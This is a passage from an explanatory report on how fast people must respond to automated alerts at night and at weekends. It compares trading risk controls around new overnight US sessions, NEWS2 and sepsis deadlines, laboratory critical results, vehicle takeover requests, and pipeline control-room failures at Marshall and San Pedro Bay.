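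ESMA says that algorithms should be explainable and that compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how they work. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. This could matter a great deal at night, because the monitor has to decide within minutes whether a strange trade is a mistake and can't call the model's developer about every one. Limits on total losses and positions are easier to apply, since nobody has to understand why the model traded.

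The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class trading as a high-risk use of AI, so its strictest duties don't apply. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

### US rules focus on the order

The main US rule, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), emphasizes stopping bad orders more than monitoring what happens afterward. It applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges and alternative trading systems (private venues that match buyers and sellers), or that let customers do so. These brokers must control the risks to their own finances, other traders and the market as a whole.

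The rule sets no deadline for a person to respond. Software checks each order against capital and credit limits and looks for duplicates and obvious errors. FINRA (2025), the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms set these limits at unreasonable levels or couldn't justify them. Others let an exchange set the limits, although the broker must keep direct and exclusive control.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their business, including trades outside the regular session of 09:30 to 16:00 New York time. In 2025, FINRA published *Extended Hours Trading*, its first chapter of guidance devoted to these trades. FINRA had found firms that lacked reasonable supervision of after-hours trading, including ways to identify and report possible manipulation. It doesn't say how many firms, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

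Several pieces of FINRA's advice are useful for a night desk. They describe good practice and don't add legal requirements.

- Controls should cover all orders and all trading sessions.
- Staff should follow written steps when an order triggers a soft block, and record why they released it. A supervisor should then check whether the reasons were sound.
- Firms should consider whether backup trading arrangements and customer support are available overnight.

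A record of why somebody released an order is especially valuable at night, when the trader may have no colleague to consult. Having to write a reason may make the trader reconsider. Because a bad decision can still make money, the record also gives the morning supervisor something to check besides the result.

Temporary limit increases are another risk. Suppose a firm raises a desk's order limit from $5 million to $50 million at 15:30 for one large trade. If nobody lowers it afterwards, every algorithm on that desk runs overnight with ten times its normal limit. FINRA has found firms without adequate procedures for returning limits to their original values. Software can restore the limits automatically at the close, and FINRA suggests that firms check that this works.

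### Trading 23 hours a day

These rules will soon matter for many more hours. Five US exchanges (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X) planned to start overnight trading at 21:00 New York time on Sunday 6 December 2026. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours.

The trading week runs from 21:00 on Sunday to 20:00 on Friday, with a one-hour pause at 20:00 from Monday to Thursday. That is 115 hours, up from 80. The new session lasts from 21:00 until about 04:00, which is 02:00 to 09:00 in London and, in winter, 11:00 to 18:00 in Tokyo. Cooley's *24-Hour Trading*, a law firm's summary of Nasdaq's plans, notes that the overnight session will also open on the evening of a public holiday from Monday to Thursday. A US firm that wants to trade every session will therefore need people at work on Thanksgiving evening.

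Investors could already trade US shares overnight on four alternative trading systems. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that overnight trading made up about 0.9% of share volume but had grown by 359% in a year. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), an Associated Press report from hours before the launch, puts the share at 0.8% for the second quarter, up from 0.1% in 2021. It also cites an analyst at J.P. Morgan Asset Management who expected wider gaps between buying and selling prices and larger short-term price moves than during the day.

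The exchanges have added some protection. Mint reports that overnight, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and Cboe EDGX won't carry out market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Traders have to use limit orders, which state the worst price they will accept.

Temporary rules that the SEC approved in August also keep overnight prices within a band. For most shares, the exchanges use two reference prices, the official close and the last qualifying trade as of 19:30. Overnight prices can't go more than 20% below the lower one or above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $52, the band runs from $40 to $62.40.

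The bands stop trades at the worst prices, but they still allow costly mistakes. An algorithm that pays $59 for a share worth $50 stays within the band and loses $9 each time. The band doesn't limit how often this can happen, so the firm still needs its own limits and somebody to watch them.

Traders might also manipulate the bands. In the example, one qualifying trade at $60 just before 19:30 would raise the upper limit to $72. FINRA advises firms to review trades that seem designed to manipulate the bands or that appear to fall outside them.

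### Daytime limits in a thin market

A thin market has few buyers and sellers, so even a modest order can move the price, and limits that work at noon can be almost useless.

Suppose ten million of a company's shares trade on a typical day, and a firm blocks any order for more than 1% of that, or 100,000 shares. That many shares trade in about four minutes of the regular session. If only 0.9% of the volume trades overnight, the whole night's volume is 90,000 shares, so the limit would allow an order larger than everything else that trades that night. To cap orders at 1% of overnight volume, the firm would have to lower the limit to 900 shares.

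The true figure varies by company. According to the ABC News report, analysts expect overnight trading to concentrate in larger companies, so a firm might need an even lower limit for a small company's shares, or might decide not to trade them at night.

Splitting a large order into small ones can also get it past a limit. An algorithm could divide 100,000 shares into 500 orders of 200, each under the 900-share limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to both the original order and the small ones, and to check their running total. FINRA suggests comparing the current price with the price when the first small order was sent, which shows whether the algorithm's orders are moving the price against it.

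The time between orders also matters, because new sellers take a while to appear after a large purchase. FINRA criticises firms that ignore this delay when they set their limits. A pause of a few seconds may be enough at noon but much too short at 03:00.

Price checks can block too many orders at night. Many compare an order's price with the last trade's, which may be hours old. If a company announces bad results at 22:00 and its shares are now worth 12% less, a check that allows a 5% difference will reject every sensible order. The monitor then gets many false alarms on the kind of night when a real one is most likely. FINRA recommends having a substitute reference price ready, such as the best current buying and selling prices, though these can also be unreliable when hardly anyone is trading.

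Separate limits for each session would deal with much of this. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, to also measure the effect of the firm's orders during the session and adjust the controls. But there will be little data for this on the first nights, so it would be safer to start with very low limits and raise them slowly.

### The argument over longer hours

The SEC held a roundtable on 17 September 2026 about the move towards 24-hour trading, with preparation and resilience on the agenda. According to Mondaq, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that longer hours would let investors react to news sooner and reduce the risk that builds up while markets are closed. He said they would also match trading hours abroad and attract more foreign capital, but that wider access had to be balanced with investor protection.

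Overnight trading reduces risk for investors, who can now sell at 22:00 when a company announces bad news. But the nightly closure used to stop a firm's faulty algorithm from doing more damage on an exchange between 20:00 and 04:00, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

Longer hours also leave less time for repairs. The exchanges used to close for eight hours on weeknights and now close for one. Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week* questions whether they can manage this smoothly, and recalls that a connection problem between NYSE Arca and Nasdaq's data system led to a halt in Nasdaq trading in August 2013. Nasdaq's Chuck Mack replied that exchanges already design their systems with maintenance, software updates and backups in mind.

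That answer is stronger for the exchanges than for the smaller firms that trade on them. A firm that updates its software during the pause will start using the new version at 21:00, after most of its developers have gone home. Since changes cause many faults, this is a bad time to find one. Non-urgent updates would be safer at the weekend, when the exchanges still close for 49 hours.

The exchanges have accepted that one hour isn't always enough. If a company splits its shares in two, for example, every firm has to adjust its prices and orders, or its software may mistake the change for a 50% fall. Exchanges will halt trading in such shares at 20:00 and normally resume it at 08:00 the next day. They will do the same for mergers, large dividends and several other events. These halts delay the cases most likely to need a person until more people are at work.

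Staffing is harder to solve with a rule. The overnight sessions make up 35 of the 115 hours, or 30%, but so far account for only about 1% of the volume, so an hour of overnight staffing covers roughly a fiftieth as much trading as an hour at other times. Protos expects market makers and institutions to benefit most, because they have the money and employees to trade at night. Smaller firms will be tempted to run the same algorithms with fewer people watching.

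Trading firms don't have to take part in the new overnight sessions. Mint reports that Interactive Brokers and TradeStation planned to offer them from the first evening, while Fidelity intends to start with a 22-hour day by summer 2027. A firm with an Asian office can hand over to colleagues there during their daytime. A firm without one can stop its algorithms at 20:00, cancel any remaining orders and miss about 1% of the day's trading. If overnight volume grows at the same rate again while total volume stays flat, that share would rise to about 4% within a year.

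## How fast must clinicians respond to automated alerts at night and at weekends?

An adult at high risk from sepsis in an English hospital should get antibiotics within an hour, even if the alert comes at night or at the weekend. Trading rules require action "as soon as possible", but medical guidance often sets a time limit in hours, based on how ill the patient seems.

Most automated systems in medicine raise an alert and leave the decision to a clinician, so the patient goes untreated if nobody responds. A bank's software can hold a suspicious transfer until morning, but hospital software can't stop an infection from progressing while the patient waits.

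### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a score

NHS hospitals track patients with NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) designed it for patients aged 16 or over who aren't pregnant. A nurse takes six measurements, and each scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points.

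Suppose that at 03:00 a nurse checks a man with a chest infection.

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97%, without extra oxygen | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 mmHg | 2 |
| Pulse | 88 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Newly confused | 3 |
| Temperature | 37.6°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

In hospitals with electronic records, software can add up the points and send the alert. The responses below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

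| Score | Check the patient at least | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Nobody extra; routine checks continue |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | Every hour | The patient's medical team |
| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgently, a clinician or team competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuously | As an emergency, a team with critical care skills |

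Three of this patient's seven points come from confusion, which is easy to miss in someone who is half asleep. If the nurse mistook it for drowsiness and recorded him as alert, he would score 4, and the nurse would decide whether to call anyone. The alert therefore depends on an accurate bedside check, although the Royal College considers a score of 4 unlikely with these breathing and blood pressure readings because an infected patient usually has another abnormal reading.

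The Royal College wants electronic systems to keep the standard alert thresholds at night, and hospitals to guarantee the same urgency and skill of response at all hours. A hospital is supposed to provide enough staff for its threshold rather than raise the threshold when staff are scarce, as a bank can. The college doesn't define "urgent" in minutes and leaves the exact speed of response to each hospital.

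Workload influenced where the college set the thresholds. The first version of the score called for the same response to a 3 on one measurement as to a total of 5. An analysis of patient data found that escalating both would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so the college now asks for a lower-level review when a patient scores 3 on one measurement.

The college's report estimates that about 5% of patients in an acute admissions area score 5 or more, as do about 20% of all sets of measurements in a large hospital. Both figures could be right, because patients with high scores are checked more often. If 5 patients in 100 score 5 or more and are checked hourly, and the other 95 are checked every six hours, a 12-hour night produces 60 sets from the first group and 190 from the second, so 24% of the sets score 5 or more. Most of those alerts would be repeats about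 patients the night team already knows, and software could help by marking the new ones.

### From a score to a treatment deadline

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. NICE writes clinical guidance for England, and its *Managing suspected sepsis* uses NEWS2 scores to set deadlines for patients with a suspected or confirmed infection. The last column shows these deadlines for a score calculated at 03:00.

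| Score | Clinical review | Antibiotics | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Urgently | Within 1 hour | 04:00 |
| 5–6 | Within 1 hour | A clinician can defer them for up to 3 hours | 06:00 |
| 1–4 | Within 1 hour | A clinician can defer them for up to 6 hours | 09:00 |

The patient in the example should have antibiotics by 04:00. If the nurse had missed his confusion, a doctor could have waited until 09:00.

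A hospital can't leave patients with a low score of 3 or 4 for the day shift, because a clinician at least as senior as a doctor in the second year after qualifying has to consider whether to defer their antibiotics. The clinician should use any delay to look for a more specific diagnosis.

NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a draft update that kept the existing deadlines, requires a senior decision-maker to attend in person if a high-risk patient doesn't respond within an hour of treatment. A patient treated at 04:00 who hasn't responded by 05:00 would need a senior clinician at the bedside soon afterwards, so the hospital needs one on site or close by. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians, lists a further update in September 2026 with the same maximum waits of three and six hours.

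The response deadline is measured from when somebody calculates the patient's score, which may be long after the patient begins to deteriorate. A patient who scores 2 at 21:00 may not be checked again until 03:00. If he deteriorates at 21:30 and gets antibiotics at 04:00, the hospital has met its one-hour deadline after the 03:00 check, but he has waited six and a half hours for treatment. More frequent checks might reduce the delay more than faster responses from doctors, although they would also wake more patients.

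Patients with higher scores are more likely to die. The Royal College of Physicians reports that, among 2,003 emergency department patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those with a first score of 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% for scores of 5–6, 13.3% for 7–8 and 27.6% for 9 or more. The antibiotic deadline drops from three hours to one at a score of 7, but the risk rises only slightly between 5–6 and 7–8, so the exact cut-off is partly a practical choice.

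Clinicians can depart from the deadlines because NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) isn't mandatory, though NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account. A doctor who examined the patient and had a reason to wait could defend a late dose more easily than a hospital where nobody was free.

### Laboratory results after the surgery closes

Laboratories have a different problem, because the doctor who ordered a test may have gone home. For example, a family doctor may take a blood sample on Friday afternoon that the laboratory tests at 19:30, after the surgery has closed until Monday.

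*The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) gives the Royal College of Pathologists' current advice, which each laboratory adapts with local doctors. Staff should report the most urgent results to a clinician within two hours, usually by telephone. For other results that come up out of hours, they have 24 hours to reach the family doctor or the out-of-hours service. The limits below are for adults.

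| Result | Patient of a family doctor | Patient in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium of 2.5 mmol/L or less, or 6.5 or more | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Sodium of 120 mmol/L or less, or 160 or more | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Magnesium of 0.4 mmol/L or less | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Lithium of 1.5 mmol/L or more | 24 hours | 2 hours |

Suppose the Friday sample shows a potassium level of 6.8, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Staff first rule out a false result, since potassium leaks from blood cells in an old or damaged sample. They then phone the out-of-hours service, whose doctor has probably never met the patient and needs an address, a phone number and any relevant history. They record who took the call and when. The two-hour limit covers only the call, after which the doctor still has to find the patient and arrange treatment.

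Croal and Godber say some results can wait until the next working day, but they assume that the laboratory finds them between Sunday and Thursday, when the surgery will open the next morning. A result from Friday evening would wait about 60 hours, so a faster call may be justified. The UK's rules on delayed payments, by contrast, allow a longer wait over a weekend.

Under the same advice, microbiology staff shouldn't routinely email a critical result to a consultant without also telephoning the clinical team, unless they have arranged to use an inbox monitored at all hours. Tesco Bank lost most of a Saturday by relying on email in this way.

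A laboratory also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Under Urgent Care 24's *GP Pathology Lab Results* (2018), a local procedure from an out-of-hours provider, laboratory staff call the family doctor first, then the practice nurse or receptionist. If that fails, or the surgery is closed, they call the out-of-hours service. In Australia, pathologists who can't reach the doctor sometimes call the patient, an ambulance or the police, according to the Australian Medical Association's *Contact numbers for after-hours reporting of urgent pathology test results*. Croal and Godber recommend giving critical results only to the clinical team, so a British laboratory has fewer options.

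These plans matter because calls sometimes go wrong. More than 40% of 74 English laboratories surveyed in 2010 had had difficulty reporting potentially critical results to out-of-hours providers, according to archived advice from the Royal College of Pathologists. Some staff didn't know whom to contact when a surgery was closed. Electronic alerts could show whether a clinician has received and read a result, but Croal and Godber consider such systems to be at an early stage.

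### Why heart implants can wait until Monday

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators can send alerts from a patient's home. *HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management of the remote device clinic* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023) considers it reasonable for clinics to review high-priority alerts within one business day. An alert at 18:00 on Friday could therefore wait until the end of Monday, about three days. Clinics should tell patients and carers that monitoring does not replace an emergency service, and patients should have their own emergency plan.

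The slower standard is reasonable partly because most devices keep working while an alert is unanswered. A defibrillator that detects a dangerous rhythm gives a shock automatically, and a patient who feels it can call an ambulance. Monitoring also helps the clinic find faults that it might otherwise not discover until the next appointment.

Most alerts don't need urgent action. Ferrick and colleagues cite a study in which 66.7% of monitored patients had an abnormal event, but only 4.1% had a critical one. They also cite figures for an average clinic, which has 5,758 patients and receives 1,335 remote transmissions a week, each taking 11.5 to 13.6 minutes to review. If these arrived evenly through the week, reviewing them immediately would occupy the equivalent of 1.5 to 1.8 people around the clock.

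Relying on patients to call an ambulance is less reliable when the device itself may be failing, because a patient with a faulty lead may feel nothing. Ferrick and colleagues reserve red alerts for problems that could leave the patient without the device's therapy. Some devices help by warning the patient with a sound or vibration. A clinic could also have someone check only the red alerts at weekends.

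Ferrick and colleagues found no evidence that alerts need an immediate response outside working hours. But they note that nobody had investigated whether responding during those hours would help, so the lack of evidence does little to show that waiting is safe.

### Does a faster response save lives?

Trials suggest that automated alerts can save lives, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from speed.

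*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of software that estimates patients' risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Nurses tend to check more often on patients who worry them, and the software detects this. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use the software or continue as usual, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in units with the software had a 35.6% lower risk of death and were more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

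*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler alert, based on a fixed rule, in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The wards began using the alert in random order. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of death within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that sicker patients or better wards explain these results. But the alerts could change which patients staff noticed and what treatment they gave, as well as how quickly they arrived, and neither trial compared a ten-minute response with a one-hour response.

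In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without a sepsis alert that doctors and pharmacists could see. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. This is better evidence for responding quickly, though it comes from one hospital, and the pharmacists may have improved the treatment in other ways.

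Studies that compare fast and slow responses directly tend to have weaker designs. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients at five US hospitals. The software had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians probably confirm obvious cases sooner than puzzling ones, and a well-staffed ward may both respond faster and give better care. Adjustment can account only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

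*Increased time from physiological derangement to critical care admission associates with mortality* (Whebell, Prower and colleagues, 2021) covers a later part of the response. The same doubt applies to its finding, because patients who wait longer for critical care may have illnesses that are harder to recognise.

Researchers can't ethically delay treatment on purpose, but they could study delays that already happen. They could compare alerts that arrived when the night team was free with similar alerts that arrived when it was busy with another patient. Whether the team is busy has little to do with how ill the patient who triggered the alert is, so this comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of speed.

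### Do patients die because weekends have fewer staff?

Patients admitted to hospital at weekends are more likely to die than those admitted on weekdays, and researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to staffing.

In *Weekend hospitalization and additional risk of death*, Freemantle, Richardson and colleagues (2012) found that patients admitted to English hospitals on a Sunday were 16% more likely to die within 30 days than those admitted on a Wednesday. But patients already in hospital were 8% less likely to die on a Sunday than on a Wednesday. This suggests that low staffing is not the main cause of the higher risk for Sunday admissions, although poor care on a Sunday might not cause a death until later in the week.

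Aldridge, Bion and colleagues (2016) tested the staffing explanation more directly in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*. Across 115 hospital trusts, senior specialists provided 21.9 hours of care per ten emergency admissions on a Sunday, compared with 42.7 on a Wednesday. The odds of death were 10% higher for weekend admissions. But trusts with a bigger drop in specialist cover didn't have a significantly bigger rise in mortality.

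Part of the reason more patients die after weekend admission is that they are sicker when they arrive. In *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, Walker, Mason and colleagues (2017) studied emergency admissions in Oxford. Routine test results around the time of admission explained about a third of the extra weekend deaths, and the hospitals' workload wasn't associated with mortality.

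These findings weaken the case that adding weekend specialists would, by itself, prevent many deaths. They are less informative about alerts, because Aldridge and colleagues counted only specialists, and the first person to respond at 03:00 is usually a nurse or junior doctor. Radiologists' error rate is also higher overnight, so the effect of working conditions should not be dismissed. A hospital would learn more about its cover by recording how long a clinician takes to arrive after each alert, and comparing Sunday nights with Tuesday afternoons for patients with the same score.

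## How long do the operators of vehicles and pipelines have to respond?

Engineers usually derive the time limit for a human response from the hazard. They estimate how long a fault takes to cause harm, then subtract the time the system needs to detect the fault and the time the equipment needs to act. The remaining time is how long a person has to respond. If nobody can reliably act in that time, the response has to be automatic.

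Suppose a pump is filling a fuel tank at night. When the level reaches the alarm point, the tank has room for another 40 cubic metres. The pump adds two cubic metres a minute, so the tank will overflow in 20 minutes. The sensor and software take one minute to raise the alarm, and the valve takes two minutes to close:

20 − 1 − 2 = 17 minutes

An operator in the control room could check the level and close the valve well within 17 minutes. An operator on call at home might need five minutes to answer and another 15 to become fully alert, which is three minutes too many. The company could have software close the valve, or it could give the operator 37 minutes by either pumping at half speed overnight or setting the alarm point lower, with 80 cubic metres to spare. A lower alarm point would make the alarm go off more often.

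People also miss alarms. If the tank reaches the alarm point six times a year and the operator misses one alarm in ten, the tank will overflow about every 20 months. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a company that counts on a failure rate lower than one in ten must treat the alarm system, including the operator, as safety equipment subject to a formal standard. An automatic shut-off would help, unless it uses the same level sensor as the alarm and that sensor sticks.

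### Cars that hand back control

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads. It performs the driving task instead of the driver, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a UK government page. Cars with this system need approval under UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), which the United Nations says has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the main changes, including a higher top speed of 130 km/h and provisions on changing lanes.

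When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a request called a transition demand. Under UNECE rules, the car must then switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops by itself.

How long the car can wait for the driver depends on its speed and how early it gets a warning. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h, about 36 metres a second, when it gets a warning that the lane is closed 500 metres ahead. If it slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 163 metres to stop. That leaves 337 metres, or 9.3 seconds, for the driver to take over. At 60 km/h the driver would have almost 28 seconds. With only 200 metres' warning at 130 km/h, the driver would have one second, so the car would have to brake at once.

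The system has to deal with closer hazards by itself, because if the car in front brakes hard, there is no time to ask anybody. The copy of R157 on Lexploria sets the minimum distance to the car in front as speed multiplied by a time gap. With a gap of two seconds, a car at 130 km/h would be 72 metres behind.

Nine seconds is probably enough for a driver to take hold of the wheel, but the driver also has to work out what the traffic is doing. A driver who has dozed off at 03:00 may need several minutes to think clearly, and no car at motorway speed can give that much warning of a sudden hazard. The car's ability to stop safely therefore matters more than giving the driver a few extra seconds to respond.

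### Remote staff in California

A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can take over, so the California DMV sets time limits for the company. The company must answer an emergency crew within 30 seconds, and its vehicles must leave a closed emergency zone within two minutes. The same limits apply to driverless trucks, which the state now allows. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must also provide a manual override, which should let a fire crew move a vehicle without waiting for remote staff.

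Whether a vehicle can meet the two-minute limit depends on the traffic. At 30 km/h it would travel a kilometre in two minutes, but at walking pace only about 170 metres. A car could easily leave a street where one house is on fire, but it might not get out of a large zone in traffic like that after San Francisco's power cut, however quickly staff responded.

### The rupture at Marshall

Oil pipelines have control rooms staffed day and night, but a rupture can still go unrecognised for many hours. At 17:58 on Sunday 25 July 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. It released 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) of crude oil, some of which reached the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's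 *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

Enbridge ran the pipeline from Edmonton in Alberta, where it was two hours earlier. The times below are Michigan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 17:58 | The pipe bursts in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear |
| 18:03 | By now the software has also raised a severe leak alarm |
| 20:00–20:30 | The night shift takes over |
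| 21:25 | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| Monday 04:04 | The night operator restarts the pumps |
| 05:03 | The operator stops them |
| 06:35 | A shift lead telephones the on-call supervisor |
| 07:20–07:52 | The operator runs the pumps again |
| 08:00–08:30 | The day shift takes over |
| 10:16 | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look |
| 11:17 | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek |
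| 11:18 | Staff close the valves on either side of the rupture |

The leak alarm came from software that compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. A specialist analyst interpreted its alarms for the operators. On Sunday evening the analyst blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that can look like a leak on the control screens. The alarm then cleared because the pumps were off and the oil was no longer flowing, and the staff stopped worrying about it.

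Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a shift change, but did not require them to write it down. The night operator and one of the night shift leads later said that nobody had told them about the leak alarm, which was the best clue to why the pressure at Marshall was zero.

Leak alarms returned eight minutes after the first restart. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or it was leaking. By about 05:00, oil was entering the line at around 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Under Enbridge's procedures, a difference of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak. The shift lead had the operator stop the pumps, but the team still thought the cause was column separation.

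The shift lead called the on-call supervisor at 04:35 Edmonton time. The analyst joined the call and said the alarm was false, and the supervisor told them to try again. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst. The agency had no detailed sleep records, so it isn't clear whether tiredness contributed.

The second attempt to start the line also failed. The operator told staff at the terminal, "Something about this feels wrong", and went off shift soon after. A day operator then checked the records and noticed the sudden fall in pressure on Sunday evening. When a shift lead raised the problem with the regional manager, the manager replied that people would have noticed and smelled a rupture, and had no objection to the control room starting the line a third time.

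Residents and local businesses smelled the oil and made eight calls to 911 over about 14 hours. After the first call, firefighters searched with gas detectors, which were unlikely to detect oil unless they were very close to it, and found nothing. Dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already investigated. Neither the firefighters nor the dispatchers called Enbridge.

### The deadline that mattered

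Enbridge's emergency plan assumed that staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. During one leak, they took 17 hours and 20 minutes.

However, most of the damage came late in that period, when the two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total. Anyone who recognised the rupture before 04:04 on Monday could have prevented all of that, so the control room had ten hours in which even a slow response would have helped greatly. A note at the shift change or a call from the fire department might have been enough.

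### Why the ten-minute rule failed

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation: operators had to shut down a line if they couldn't explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company introduced it after another of its pipelines ruptured in Minnesota in 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons. In that case too, staff had blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and had kept pumping for more than an hour.

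On Monday morning, staff ran the pumps for 59 minutes and then for 32. At the average rate over both runs, ten minutes of pumping would have released about 75,000 gallons, roughly a ninth of what they pumped.

During the first run, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed time to refill a drained pipe before the ten minutes began. The estimated refill time was 20 minutes, so even the draft didn't justify 59 minutes. The approved procedure also required the shift lead to have somebody on the ground check for a leak before a restart. The night shift got the supervisor's permission to restart, but nobody did the check.

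An operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. According to the NTSB, analysts attributed so many leak alarms to column separation that pumping for longer seemed a normal way to clear them. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had misread the alarms and had not followed its approved procedures.

The NTSB also criticised how the team worked together. Operators had the authority to stop the line without fear of punishment, but they deferred to the analyst, who wasn't their leader. Enbridge trained its operators mostly as individuals and didn't regularly test the analysts, shift leads or supervisors after they qualified. The analysts' instructions were to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision to the operator, but the control room heard that the alarm was false. An unreliable alarm is a reason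 to look for other evidence, and there was plenty, including the zero pressure and the missing oil. The land around Marshall was also fairly flat, which made column separation less likely.

### Thirty minutes to close the valves

The US pipeline regulator PHMSA tightened its requirements in *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022). Companies that install valves under the rule must close them as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The rule covers new or replaced onshore pipelines at least six inches in diameter, according to Valve Magazine (2022), so many older pipelines are exempt.

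The 30-minute limit starts when the company identifies the rupture, not at the first alarm. Staff at Marshall closed the valves about a minute after the telephone call, so they would have met this deadline. The Louisiana Administrative Code's version of the rule also requires a company to act as soon as practicable on signs of a possible rupture, such as unexplained changes in pressure or flow. This requirement comes closer to addressing what went wrong at Marshall, but it sets no specific time limit for deciding whether the signs are real.

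Companies also have to hold drills to show they can close the valves in time. According to a presentation from the National Academies, a company that fails a drill has seven days to put other shut-off measures in place and 12 months to comply. Telling staff about a rupture at the start of a drill wouldn't test whether the night shift can recognise one.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

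The best-known guide to industrial alarms is *Alarm Systems* (2024) by EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits from EEMUA's 1999 guidelines.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Normal running | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 | Probably too many |
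| Just after something goes wrong | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| Just after something goes wrong | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

Chemical Engineering reports that EEMUA's guide and two international standards treat two alarms in ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over the long term. That is 12 an hour, which leaves five minutes for each alarm and no time for other work. These targets are rules of thumb that come largely from companies' practical experience.

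Many control rooms exceed them. Chemical Processing cites one study in which 37 operators' consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, and a British government study in which the average was five. In the British study, monthly peaks averaged 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes on 95% of the consoles. An alarm flood is more alarms than an operator can manage. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives the example of a flood that begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

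At Marshall, the operator received at least 11 alarms in the first five minutes, just enough to count as an alarm flood, while also running three other pipelines. Every alarm made the same sound. The operator still noticed the leak alarm and passed it on, but the team misinterpreted it.

Alarm limits would have helped even less in San Pedro Bay, off California, in 2021. PHMSA (2023) counted more than 83 leak alarms over about 14 hours before the controller shut down a leaking pipeline. That is about six an hour, half the recommended maximum, although the controller will have had other alarms too. A low alarm rate gives staff time to think about each alarm, but they may still not believe it.

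### Do fixed limits work?

The pipeline company in San Pedro Bay had a stricter limit than Enbridge, requiring a shutdown at the first leak alarm, but its staff didn't follow it either (NTSB, 2023). The NTSB found that frequent earlier alarms about lost communications had contributed to the staff's disbelief of the leak alarms. *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* records that the first alarm came at 16:10 and that controllers then stopped and restarted the line seven times. They stopped it for the last time at 06:04 the next morning, and a boat crew saw the oil two hours later.

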